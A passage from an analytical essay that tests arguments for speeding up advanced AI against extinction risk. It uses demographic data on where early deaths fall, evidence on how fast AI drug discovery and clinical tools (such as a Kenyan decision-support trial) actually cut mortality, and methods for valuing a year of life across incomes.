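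The weight also changes how much a pause must lower the risk of extinction to be justified. If both kinds of death count equally, a one-year pause must lower the risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point at today's death rate. If a death that AI causes counts ten times as much as one it fails to prevent, a reduction of less than a tenth of a point is enough. An opponent who regards the pause itself as killing people would reject the extra weight and keep the higher requirement.

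## Where early death and illness fall, and which measure to use

The calculations so far have used one death rate and one remaining life expectancy for the whole world, but both vary between countries. Europe's yearly death rate is about 50% higher than Africa's, even though Europeans live 15 years longer. Whether people in poor countries have the most to gain from faster AI therefore depends on how we measure the gain.

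### How much of the burden falls on poor countries

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates deaths and illness in every country, measures harm in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. For each death, it counts the years a person of that age could expect to live if death rates matched the lowest seen anywhere. A newborn's death counts for almost 90 years and a death at 80 for about ten. The study then adds time spent in ill health, weighted by severity, so five years with a condition rated at 0.2 count as one DALY.

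The project's paper *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* estimates the world's total for 2023 at about 2.8 billion DALYs, or roughly four months of healthy life per person. Heart disease and stroke are the largest causes. Newborn disorders and lower respiratory infections such as pneumonia are the largest among infections and conditions linked to pregnancy, birth and malnutrition. The paper attributes nearly half of all DALYs to the 88 risk factors, including 8.4 percent to high blood pressure. The other leading risks are fine-particle air pollution, high blood sugar, smoking, and low birthweight or early birth.

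Most of this burden falls outside the countries that the World Bank classes as low-income, although people often say it is concentrated in low-income countries. That group contains less than a tenth of the world's people and excludes India and Nigeria, which are lower-middle-income. For the group to account for half of the world's DALYs, each person in it would have to lose more than a year and a half of healthy life every year. At Africa's death rate, people would lose an average of only about two-thirds of a year each to early death, even if everyone who died were a newborn.

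The claim is more accurate for "low- and middle-income countries", but that group includes most of humanity and would bear most of the burden even if health were equal everywhere. INED's *All countries*, a table of UN projections for 2026 from the French demographic institute, helps separate the effect of population size from that of health. Africa, Asia and Latin America together have about 86 percent of the world's people and about 80 percent of its deaths, but about 98 percent of deaths in the first year of life. Africa alone has 19 percent of the world's people and 58 percent of its infant deaths.

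Counting years lost instead of deaths gives more weight to deaths in childhood. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy*, another paper from the Global Burden of Disease project, reports that 60.1 million people died in 2023, 4.67 million of them under five. These children accounted for 8 percent of deaths but, at almost 90 years lost each, roughly 15 percent of all DALYs.

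The figures for the poorest countries are also the least certain, because many deaths there go unrecorded and researchers have to estimate them. The project's 2023 edition raised its estimates of mortality among sub-Saharan Africans aged 5 to 14 by an average of 87 percent, and lowered those for people aged 50 and over by 13 percent. Shifting estimated deaths from older to younger people in this way can substantially change the years of life lost, even if the total number of deaths stays about the same.

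Early death also affects rich countries. Mortality among people in their thirties rose by 50 percent in high-income North America between 2011 and 2023.

### Why a poor region can have a low death rate

The crude death rate is a year's deaths divided by the population, with no adjustment for age. The next table gives INED's figures for 2026. The last column is calculated from INED's birth, infant death and overall death rates.

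| Region | Life expectancy at birth | Share aged 65 and over | Deaths per 1,000 people | Infants' share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 64.4 | 3.8% | 7.5 | 17% |
| Asia | 75.4 | 10.5% | 7.2 | 3.6% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 76.2 | 10.5% | 6.8 | 2.4% |
| Northern America | 80.1 | 19.0% | 8.9 | 0.5% |
| Europe | 79.6 | 21.4% | 11.4 | 0.2% |
| World | 73.8 | 10.6% | 7.7 | 5.4% |

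Africa has a lower crude death rate than Europe or Northern America. The lowest rates are in Latin America and Asia, where people live much longer than in Africa but populations are not yet old.

Africa can have a lower crude death rate than Europe even if Africans face a higher risk of death at every age. Suppose that each year 60 of every 1,000 Africans over 65 die, and 5.4 of every 1,000 younger ones, while the figures for Europeans are 45 and 2.2. Africans then face a higher risk in both age groups, but because so few of them are over 65, these rates give the totals in the table, 7.5 deaths per 1,000 people in Africa and 11.4 in Europe.

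Regional averages also hide large differences between countries. In recent UN estimates, India has about 7 deaths a year per 1,000 people and the United States about 9, while Nigeria and Japan both have around 12 or 13. Nigeria's rate is high because so many children and young adults die, and Japan's because so many of its people are old. A young, poor country can therefore have a lower death rate than an old, rich one, unless its people's health is bad enough to offset their youth.

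The cutoff models calculate remaining life expectancy as one divided by the mortality rate, which fails badly with crude death rates. Africa's rate of 7.5 deaths per 1,000 people a year would imply that the average African has 133 years left to live, and Europe's rate of 11.4 would imply 88. The crude rate suits the timing rule, which depends on how many people would die during a year's delay, but the launch-or-never cutoff depends on how many years people would otherwise have left.

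### How many years people have left

Bostrom says that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. He says the gap narrows considerably when one compares average remaining years of life, because poor countries have younger populations, but that it "does not close, let alone reverse".

The data contradict this for most of the comparisons that matter. *The coming acceleration of global population ageing* (Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov, 2008) gives the average remaining years of life in several world regions, calculated by weighting the remaining life expectancy at each age by the share of the population at that age. In 2000, the average was 44.1 years in South Asia, 43.0 in North America, 41.3 in Japan and Oceania combined, and 41.0 in western Europe. In the Middle East, where the median age was about 20, it was 48.8.

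Lutz and colleagues also forecast these averages for 2020. They expected South Asia's to fall to 43.2 years, slightly below North America's 43.5 but still about three years above western Europe and Japan. They forecast only 37.3 years for eastern Europe, which is richer than South Asia.

*Aging Demographic Data Sheet 2020*, from the Austrian research institute IIASA, gives life expectancies and median ages for the World Bank's income groups, which the figures above do not cover. The table applies Bostrom's shortcut to each group, subtracting median age from life expectancy at birth. It uses the average of men's and women's life expectancies.

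| Income group | Life expectancy at birth | Median age | Difference | Shortfall from high-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63.5 | 19.0 | 44.5 | 17.4 |
| Lower-middle | 68.2 | 26.6 | 41.6 | 12.7 |
| Upper-middle | 75.6 | 35.4 | 40.2 | 5.3 |
| High | 80.9 | 41.0 | 39.9 | 0 |

By Bostrom's method, people in low-income countries have the most years left and people in high-income countries the fewest. The method is rough. It overstates the years left in poor countries because the median age of a young population is lower than the average age. It also understates years left because anyone who has reached the median age has survived childhood and can expect to live past the life expectancy at birth, which matters most where many children die. The averages that Lutz and colleagues published avoid both problems, and they also show more years left in poorer regions than in western Europe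 and Japan.

Neither source Bostrom cites settles the matter. *Average remaining lifetimes can increase as human populations age* (Sanderson and Scherbov, 2005) covers only Germany, Japan and the United States. *In a stationary population, the average lifespan of the living…* (Wrigley-Field and Feehan, 2021) presents a mathematical result for populations whose size and age structure never change, but most poor countries have populations that are growing quickly.

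Population growth is the main reason for the reversal. Goldstein explains in *Life lived equals life left in stationary populations* that the average age in a stationary population equals the average number of years left. In a growing population, young people outnumber the old, so people have more years left, on average, than they have lived. Carey and Rao (2025) calculated in *Stationary Population Dynamics Reveal a Structural Typology of Global Aging* that the average person in 2020 was 32.7 years old and had 44.2 years left. With the same death rates and a stationary population, both numbers would have been 39. The world's young age structure therefore added about five years to the average number of years left, without anyone being healthier.

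Population ageing lowers average remaining life. In the forecasts by Lutz and colleagues, average remaining life in the China region fell from 43.4 years in 2000 to 39.0 in 2020, because the population aged faster than its health improved. For Japan, Sanderson and Scherbov expected the remaining life expectancy of a person at the median age to fall from 41.1 years in 2000 to 35.0 in 2040.

Carey and Rao also group countries by the ratio of years left to years lived. They project that in 2050 the ratio will be at most 0.85 in Japan, between 0.9 and 1.1 in the United States, and still between 1.1 and 1.75 in India and Nigeria. A high ratio means that a population is young, but not necessarily that its people have many years left, since their average age may be very low.

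Nigeria could be an exception to the reversal. Its median age is about 18, but its life expectancy at birth is only in the mid-fifties, so the average Nigerian may have slightly fewer years left than the average American. Bostrom's statement may therefore be true of some pairs of countries, but it is wrong as a general statement about rich and poor countries.

Future progress would probably widen the reversal. Estimates of remaining life expectancy usually assume that today's death rates will continue, but IIASA projects that life expectancy will rise by about seven years in low-income countries by mid-century and by about four in high-income ones. A child in a poor country has decades to benefit from this. The projection predates recent cuts in foreign aid for health. These could reverse some of the progress, according to the *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries* paper, and would hit high-burden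 low-income countries hardest.

### What the correction does to the case for haste

Bostrom argues that a planner who gives extra weight to the worst-off should want AI sooner, because the worst-off have less to lose and are less able to wait. He considers the objection that poor people are younger on average, and so would do better to wait longer than rich people. He replies that poor people still have fewer years left, and concludes that this strengthens the case for speed.

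Without that link, the objection still applies. If people in poor countries have at least as many years left as people in rich ones, they have at least as much to lose from a catastrophe. A 20-year-old in a low-income country is also much more likely to survive a ten-year delay than a 75-year-old in Japan.

Supporters of haste can still point to other disadvantages. Poverty itself may make the present less worth protecting, though that concerns the quality of life, not its length. A planner could also give priority to people whose whole lives will be short, instead of those with few years left. Bostrom prefers this to giving priority to people who have lived fewer years so far. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 from a genetic disease, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger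 claim, and a rule based on total lifespan treats the two equally.

By that rule, people in poor countries are still worse off on average, since their total lifespans are shorter. But the rule doesn't favour everyone in those countries. Bostrom notes that newborns there have a short expected lifespan, while young adults have already survived the most dangerous years and can expect a fairly long one. The people who will die young have the strongest claims, but a planner cannot identify most of them in advance.

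### Catch-up in mortality

The right measure also depends on what AI does. It might bring death rates in poor countries down towards those of rich countries without lengthening the maximum lifespan, which is called catch-up in mortality. In that case, a child saved from pneumonia might live another 80 years and an 85-year-old only another six, so years of life lost are a better measure than deaths.

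People in poor countries would gain most by this standard. If death rates everywhere matched those of high-income countries, a newborn in a low-income country could expect 17 more years of life and one in a lower-middle-income country 13 more. Adults would gain less, because part of the gap comes from deaths in childhood, which they have already survived. People in high-income countries would, by definition, gain nothing.

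Infant deaths alone show how uneven the loss is. If each one means the loss of 80 years of life, Africa loses about 37 days of life per person every year, Asia about eight days, Northern America a day and a half, and Europe less than one day. These figures, calculated from INED's rates, cover only deaths in the first year of life, so they leave out deaths from malaria, HIV, childbirth and injuries at later ages.

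DALYs suit a broader version of catch-up in which AI also relieves illness. Including illness narrows the gap between rich and poor countries, because rich countries have older populations, with more cancer, dementia and other chronic disease. Age-standardised rates show what a country's burden would be if its population had a standard mix of ages. They are useful for comparing health systems but a poor guide to when a planner should launch AI, because that decision affects existing people at their actual ages.

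### Radical life extension

If AI ended ageing, the order would reverse. Each person who died during a delay would lose about the same number of years of life, 1,400 on Bostrom's assumption, so the crude death rate would be the right measure.

At that value, delaying AI by one year would lose about 16 years of life per person in Europe, 12 in Northern America, 10.5 in Africa and 10 in Asia. Ageing rich countries therefore have the most to gain per person from faster AI, although the difference is much smaller than the difference in infant deaths between Africa and Europe. More than half of the deaths would still be in Asia, where more than half of the world's people live.

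There is a range of possibilities between these two kinds of benefit. Suppose AI could save anyone who would otherwise die this year, and that each survivor would then live as long as people of that age do in the healthiest countries. Suppose also that this would give the average person saved 40 more years in Africa and 13 in Europe, which are plausible figures chosen for illustration. A year's delay would then cost 300 years of life per 1,000 Africans and about 150 per 1,000 Europeans. If AI also slowed ageing and added X further years to each life saved, the costs would be equal when:

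7.5 × (40 + X) = 11.4 × (13 + X)

Africa and Europe would lose equally per person from delay if AI added about 39 years of life. If AI added less, Africa would lose more, and if it added more, Europe would. Northern America's death rate is only slightly higher than Africa's, so if the average person saved there would gain 16 years without AI's added years, AI would have to add more than a century before Northern America lost more than Africa. A treatment that added ten or twenty healthy years would be a historic achievement, but Africa would still lose the most from delaying it.

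All these comparisons assume that the benefits reach every country at once, and that AI can prevent deaths from poverty as easily as deaths from old age. If rich countries got the treatments first, they would gain more from speed under either kind of benefit.

Counting only people alive today also favours rich countries with older populations. Nearly all the infants who would die during a ten-year delay have not yet been born, so a strict person-affecting calculation leaves them out. In Africa this excludes about a sixth of all deaths, the ones that take away the most years of life, while in Europe it excludes almost none.

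## How much of this burden AI could remove, and how soon

The models assume, without argument, that successful AI would lower death rates, and their cutoffs depend on this. Before a new treatment can lower death rates, someone has to discover it, test it on patients and get it approved by regulators. Manufacturers then have to make it at a price health services can pay, and a nurse or doctor has to give it to the right person. AI may greatly speed up discovery, but many early deaths in poor countries happen because existing treatments are too expensive, out of stock or badly used.

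### A century of medicine in ten years

The best-known optimistic forecast is by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guesses that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He hopes the results would include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, cutting cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years.

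Amodei argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, and that more talent could speed up these discoveries at least tenfold. The same few researchers often make several of them, and some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei doubts that AI could do a century's work in one year, because cells grow at a fixed speed and many experiments have to wait for earlier results.

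Some of the predictions go further than this argument supports. Amodei says cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for several decades. At that rate, they would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100. A 95 percent fall would take almost 150 years of progress, more than Amodei expects AI to compress.

The prediction about lifespan is weaker. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years during the 20th century, so Amodei considers another doubling "on trend". But Amodei acknowledges that the earlier rise came mostly from preventing childhood deaths, which did not require slower ageing. Amodei also mentions drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent. The same gain would extend a 75-year human life to at most 112 years. Jones's cutoff of 29 percent depends on slower ageing, the part of the forecast with the least support.

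Dogum (2026), who edits a trade publication on drug discovery, writes in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that he is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases within ten years. Dogum thinks people understand too little about biology for even a superintelligence to work out the rest from what is known. Amodei agrees that good data are scarce but expects AI to collect more by designing experiments and directing robots or people to run them. The two disagree mainly about how fast AI could do this, and there is little evidence so far either way.

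### Discovery and trials

By September 2025, investors had put more than $18 billion into over 200 companies that use AI to develop medicines, and 75 of the resulting drugs or vaccines had entered trials, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). A year later, no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

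Among drugs credited to AI, the closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the chronic skin disease psoriasis. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). After 16 weeks, 35 percent of patients taking it had completely clear skin, compared with 14 percent of those taking a rival drug. The drug would improve many people's lives but would probably prevent few deaths. It is also debatable whether AI discovered it. Nimbus Therapeutics found it by combining physics-based simulations with machine learning, and the company's head of research rejects the phrase "first AI-approved drug" for a compound that dates from 2020.

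Generative AI proposed both the drug rentosertib and the protein it blocks. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that often kills within a few years. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres among those on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres among those on a placebo. A larger trial began in September 2026, with about 320 patients at 47 centres in China. Each patient will take the drug or a placebo for a year, and the main results are due in October 2029. If the drug works, it could be one of the first from AI to lengthen lives, but testing will take at least three more years.

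AI seems to help most at the start of testing. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a 2024 analysis of companies built around AI, reported that 80 to 90 percent of their molecules passed phase 1, which mainly checks safety. The FDA says that about 70 percent of all drugs pass phase 1, 33 percent pass phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent pass phase 3. At these rates, about 6 in every 100 drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 85 percent and changed nothing else, fewer than 8 in every 100 would pass all three.

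AI-discovered drugs may lose their advantage in the later phases, which test whether a drug works, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). One AI-identified candidate for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial. To raise the overall success rate substantially, AI would have to get better at predicting which biological changes will help patients. Doubling the phase 2 pass rate would double the number of successful drugs.

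Better drugs might also need shorter trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks a highly effective drug could get through trials and approval in about a year. This is plausible for an infection that lasts only weeks, but much less so for ageing, because a one-year trial cannot show directly that a treatment adds decades to life. Amodei proposes finding reliable biological signs of ageing that change quickly, but researchers would first have to establish that changing those signs makes people live longer. The treatments that raise the cutoff most are therefore likely to be among the slowest to test.

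### Approval

Regulators can already review drugs quickly when they choose to. In April 2026, the FDA approved the weight-loss pill orforglipron 50 days after its maker applied and 294 days before the official deadline (Wonder, *FDA approves first new molecular entity under National Priority Voucher Program*, 2026). In August it approved the cancer drug daraxonrasib in 40 days (BioCentury, *Six first-in-class approvals in August*, 2026). Both drugs went through a scheme that gives selected applications priority. If every drug received the same treatment, patients might get new drugs most of a year sooner, and AI could save only a few more weeks of review time.

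Fast approval has risks, because reviewers with weeks instead of months may miss more problems like those with avacopan, a drug for a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. The FDA approved it in 2021 and has now proposed withdrawing it. According to Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (2026), new evidence indicates that the drug does not work for its approved use, and the original application contained false statements. Approval in the United States also does not by itself get a drug to patients in Malawi or Bangladesh.

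### Price and supply

The *diffusion lag* is the time between a treatment becoming available in rich countries and its wide use in poor ones. For HIV, it was more than a decade. From 1996, combinations of drugs made HIV an infection that people in rich countries could live with, where before it had been fatal. A year's treatment initially cost more than $10,000. In 2001 an Indian manufacturer offered a generic version for about $350, but at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 of the more than 20 million people with HIV in sub-Saharan Africa were taking the drugs. By 2009 nearly 4 million were.

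Better science could have shortened only part of that delay, because the drugs already existed and most of the wait was for cheaper generics, foreign aid and clinics that could test patients and keep them supplied. Vaccines can be just as slow to reach people. American children began receiving a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia, in 2000, but Kenya did not add one to its routine programme until 2011. A year after the first COVID-19 vaccines won approval, most people in Africa had not received a dose.

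Amodei writes that medical innovations, once developed, are generally "successfully deployed and used". This is a fair description of rich countries, but in poor ones people can go on dying for ten years before an innovation reaches them. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. He suggests aiming for poor countries to be healthier by then than rich countries are today. Meeting that goal would take a huge effort from governments and philanthropists, and he is less confident that AI can reduce inequality than that it can invent treatments.

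The best evidence for this forecast comes from diseases that health workers can fight without seeing each patient repeatedly. Vaccination campaigns wiped out smallpox in the 1970s. A single-dose malaria vaccine would be much easier to deliver than drugs that people must take every time they fall ill, and scientists might alter mosquitoes so they no longer carry malaria. But someone with HIV or high blood pressure needs pills for life. Better logistics would help supply the pills, but the patient would still need a working clinic nearby and someone to pay.

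Faster drug discovery would help poor countries even if they still got new treatments as long after rich countries as they do now. Drug development can take up to 15 years, according to Bilodeau. If AI cut this to five years and treatments still took another ten to reach poor countries, patients there would get a new treatment 15 years after work on it began instead of 25. Patients in rich countries would also get it ten years sooner, but more patients in poor countries would die before it arrived.

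Companies also have less reason to develop drugs for people who cannot pay much. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) puts neglected tropical diseases at about 12 percent of the world's disease burden and less than 1 percent of research spending. The 12 percent looks too high for the diseases usually given that name, and would make more sense if it included malaria and tuberculosis. On either definition, their share of research spending is far smaller than their share of the burden. AI could make research on these diseases cheaper, but Rethink Priorities expects companies to keep favouring profitable markets unless governments or donors pay them to do otherwise.

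### AI in the clinic

The most detailed evidence from a poor country comes from Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries, so most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma. Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the clinical officer's notes as they are typed and warns of possible mistakes.

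One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. She said that without the tool she would have missed the problem and sent the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and prescribed medicine. Such a tool could save a life in a case like this, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

An early study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. It estimated that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda alone. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and OpenAI and Penda published the findings together (Devex, *Africa's AI health moment is here*). But fewer errors do not necessarily mean healthier patients, since many people recover from minor illnesses whatever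 the clinician does.

A randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), then tested how AI Consult affected patients. It assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the AI group had about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range was from 13 fewer to one more, so the tool may have helped slightly or not at all.

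The trial was far too small to measure an effect on deaths. Six patients died, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such rare outcomes could take more than 100,000 patients. They excluded people who needed emergency care, who were among the most likely to die. Penda also checks its clinicians' work regularly, which may have left less room for improvement than in an ordinary public clinic. But a rural clinic without computers or a reliable drug supply might not benefit at all.

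Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had given its most serious type of warning. They judged 92 percent of the warnings safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases and ignored it in 23 percent. The experts thought 72 percent of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

Good advice also has little effect if patients are not treated. High blood pressure accounts for about 8 percent of the world's DALYs, and cheap drugs for it have existed for decades. Yet among patients newly diagnosed with it, only 17 percent in the AI group and 24 percent in the other group started treatment, a gap that could be due to chance. Of the people whom clinicians identified as at risk of diabetes, about one in 20 had a test. GPT-4o is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a newer model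 might give better warnings and persuade more clinicians to act on them, but it still could not cover the cost of patients' drugs.

The tool is so cheap that even a small benefit would make it worthwhile. Running the model cost four cents per patient, so if it prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one would cost about $8, not counting computers, training and support. Agweyu and colleagues also found that antibiotic spending was 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group, which is more than the model cost to run.

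AI that reads chest X-rays can help clinics find tuberculosis sooner. MacPherson and colleagues tested this in Malawi in a trial, published in 2021, of about 1,460 adults with a cough. One group received standard care, and another had an HIV test and a chest X-ray that software checked for signs of tuberculosis. Among people who started tuberculosis treatment, the median wait was 11 days with standard care and one day with the extra tests. Earlier treatment should save some lives and prevent some infections, but the trial's main outcome was time to treatment.

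At least one AI tool has reduced deaths in a randomised trial, although the trial took place in Taiwan, which is much richer than most African countries. The software, which Lin and colleagues reported on in 2024, reads the heart's electrical signals and alerts doctors to patients at high risk of dying. Among nearly 16,000 patients, 3.6 percent of those whose doctors received the alerts died within 90 days, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. Doctors in Taiwan could respond with further tests and intensive care, which many African hospitals could not provide.

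### Deaths that existing medicine could prevent

Kruk and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2018 that 8.6 million people in 137 low- and middle-income countries died in 2016 from conditions that good health care could have treated. About 5 million of them had received poor care, and the other 3.6 million had not used health care for the condition that killed them. Together, these deaths were about 15 percent of all deaths worldwide that year.

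These figures give some reason for hope about AI. Poor care is partly a problem of missing knowledge, and a tool that costs four cents per patient could bring expert advice to places with no doctor. If such tools prevented a tenth of the 5 million deaths, they would save half a million people a year. The Kenyan trial gives no direct evidence of such an effect, but it doesn't rule one out, because it excluded emergencies and took place in unusually well-run clinics. Clinicians in the trial often ignored the advice.

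The same figures raise a problem for the cutoff calculation. In Jones's model with γ at 2, a 15 percent fall in mortality would justify an extinction risk of about 8 percent, even without extra growth. But existing medicine could prevent these deaths. If governments and donors paid for trained staff, drugs and working clinics, they could save many of the same people without advanced AI or its extinction risk.

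Supporters of faster AI can reply that governments and donors have had decades to do this and have not, so the planner should compare AI with what will probably happen without it, not with what an ideal world would do. This is reasonable if the planner can choose only whether to launch AI. But the global planner in these calculations acts for all of humanity, and it would be odd for such a planner to accept a risk of extinction rather than pay for clinics.

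Recent cuts to US foreign aid show how much health depends on money. Cavalcanti and colleagues projected in *The Lancet* in 2025 that the cuts would cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including about 4.5 million among children under five. The projection assumes that the cuts last, that nobody else fills the gap, and that past aid saved as many lives as a statistical comparison of countries suggests, so the true number could be much lower. Fourteen million people are about 0.17 percent of humanity. If the projection is right and a death from AI counts the same as a death from disease, restoring the aid would save as many expected lives as lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.17 percentage points.

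The number of deaths AI could prevent also affects how long it is worth waiting for safer AI. If AI could prevent only the 8.6 million deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced extinction risk by about a tenth of a percentage point. If AI could prevent every death, the reduction would need to be about three-quarters of a point. The first figure is somewhat low, because many of the 8.6 million die young and lose more years than the average person has left.

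### Obstacles outside medicine

Rethink Priorities thinks AI is most useful where the main obstacle is a lack of information. It can help identify a disease, find a promising molecule or forecast the weather for farmers. It helps less where the main obstacle is a lack of roads, electricity, staff or political will. New diagnostic tests still need trained workers and reliable supplies, so Rethink Priorities recommends that donors pay for the workers and supplies along with the AI tools.

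AI could also make some of these problems worse. Governments have often invested in health and education partly because they needed productive workers and public support. If machines did more of the work and AI made it cheaper to watch and control the population, a repressive government might have less reason to keep people healthy. Doctors and nurses might leave such a country, and automation in rich countries could take away the factory jobs that have lifted many countries out of poverty. A Rethink Priorities essay concludes that these harms might outweigh gains in health and agriculture, but it does not estimate how many lives could be lost.

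Rethink Priorities also leaves out superintelligence, which might design cheap robots to build roads and care for patients, or find ways to make clinics run well under a weak government. Amodei similarly expects AI to get around many obstacles over time. But he considers corruption, weak institutions and distrust of treatment real difficulties, and does not think governments should hand their economic policy over to AI. Rethink Priorities and Amodei disagree more about how much intelligence can do to overcome the obstacles than about what the obstacles are.

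The owners of powerful AI may also choose not to use it for the poor. Many of the diseases that kill children in poor countries already have cures, but the families who need them often cannot pay. Critics of the optimistic view ask why companies would behave differently once they had better cures to sell. Lower costs would help, since a treatment that costs a few cents takes much less generosity to provide than one that costs $10,000. But AI would not automatically make every treatment cheap, and patents can keep prices high even when manufacturing costs almost nothing.

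### Whether narrower tools would be enough

If safer and more limited AI could provide the same medical benefits, the benefits would not justify the extra risk of a dangerous system. The cutoff should therefore compare the dangerous system with the best safer alternative instead of with no AI at all:

cutoff = 1 − (remaining years with narrower tools) / (remaining years with dangerous AI)

The next table applies this to someone who would live another 40 years without any AI. It assumes that the narrower tools carry no extinction risk and arrive at the same time as the dangerous system.

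| Remaining years with narrower tools | Cutoff if dangerous AI gives 80 years | Cutoff if dangerous AI gives 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 97% |
| 50 | 38% | 96% |
| 60 | 25% | 96% |
| 70 | 13% | 95% |
| 80 | 0% | 94% |

Narrower AI tools greatly weaken the case for a dangerous system if both would bring only ordinary medical progress. They make little difference if only the dangerous system could end ageing and people give full weight to distant years. If people discount future years at 3 percent, narrower tools that gave 80 years would lower the highest tolerable risk of catastrophe for a 1,400-year life from 44 percent to 28 percent.

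If the narrower tools took longer, the dangerous system would have a limited advantage. If the narrower tools brought the same 80 years a decade later, about 8 percent of people would die in the meantime at today's death rate, so using the dangerous system would justify a risk of at most about 8 percent.

Tools narrower than a superintelligence look sufficient for much of what AI can do to bring high death rates down to levels already achieved elsewhere. Software that reads X-rays or heart signals has a single purpose, and AI Consult uses a general model that developers have long since surpassed. Most of the remaining work is supplying drugs, training staff and persuading patients to take existing treatments. A superintelligence might do this work better, but nobody has shown that one is needed.

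Drug discovery is harder to judge. Researchers found zasocitinib with tools that existed in 2020. AlphaFold, a narrow system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, and Amodei cites it as evidence of what AI can do for biology. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a company developing medicines with AI, raised $5 billion in November to expand a specialised system for designing drugs. But none of its drugs has entered trials yet, and it combines the specialised system with AI agents that reason more broadly about biology.

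Amodei considers it a mistake to think of AI only as a tool for analysing data. His forecast of a century's progress in ten years depends on millions of AI systems, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner, that choose research questions and direct experiments. Such systems closely resemble those most likely to escape human control. AI companies also seem to expect general models to be useful in medicine. Dogum reports that Anthropic bought two biotechnology companies in 2026 and that OpenAI bought a third. However, there is no evidence yet that general models produce better drugs than specialised ones.

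Narrower tools are much less likely to escape human control, but one that designs proteins or genomes could still help someone make a deadly virus. Developers could limit who uses such a tool, and companies that make DNA could check orders for dangerous sequences. X-ray software and advice on treating pneumonia or high blood pressure need far fewer precautions, and these kinds of tools are the most directly relevant to early deaths in poor countries.

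## What a year of life is worth at different incomes

A global planner who weighs early deaths in poor countries against a risk of extinction has to decide how much to value a year of life in those countries. The planner could count every year equally, base the value on what people pay for their own safety, or calculate it from a utility function, which relates consumption to welfare.

If AI affects only health, a single country's risk cutoff does not depend on the value assigned to a year of life. That value matters once AI also raises incomes, or once the planner adds up gains across countries that would benefit by different amounts.

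### Counting every year equally

The Global Burden of Disease study gives a lost year of life the same weight in every country. If an American and a Malawian each die with 40 years left, each death counts as 40 years. Equal weighting suits a calculation that measures both medicine and extinction in years of life. But it leaves out income, so it can't measure what a family gains by escaping poverty.

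### What people pay for safety

The average American would pay a little under $1,000, or about 1.6 percent of a year's income, to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. In the poorest countries $1,000 is a whole year's income, so nobody there could pay that much to avoid the same risk. The value of a statistical life must therefore be lower in those countries.

Robinson, Hammitt and O’Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, advise analysts on how much lower to set it. They start from an American value of $9.4 million, about 160 times national income per person, and adjust it with an income elasticity, the percentage by which the value changes when income changes by 1 percent. Their preferred elasticity is 1.5:

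value of a statistical life = $9.4 million × (income / $57,900)^1.5

Income here is adjusted for local prices. At $1,000 a year, the formula gives about $21,000. Robinson and colleagues also ask analysts to repeat the calculation with an elasticity of 1, which keeps the value at 160 times income everywhere. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) estimates that the value of a statistical life averages $107,000 in low-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income ones. The last column below is calculated from these figures.

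| Method | Death in a rich country | Death in a poor country | Poor-country deaths that equal one rich-country death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal years, 40 left | 40 years | 40 years | 1 |
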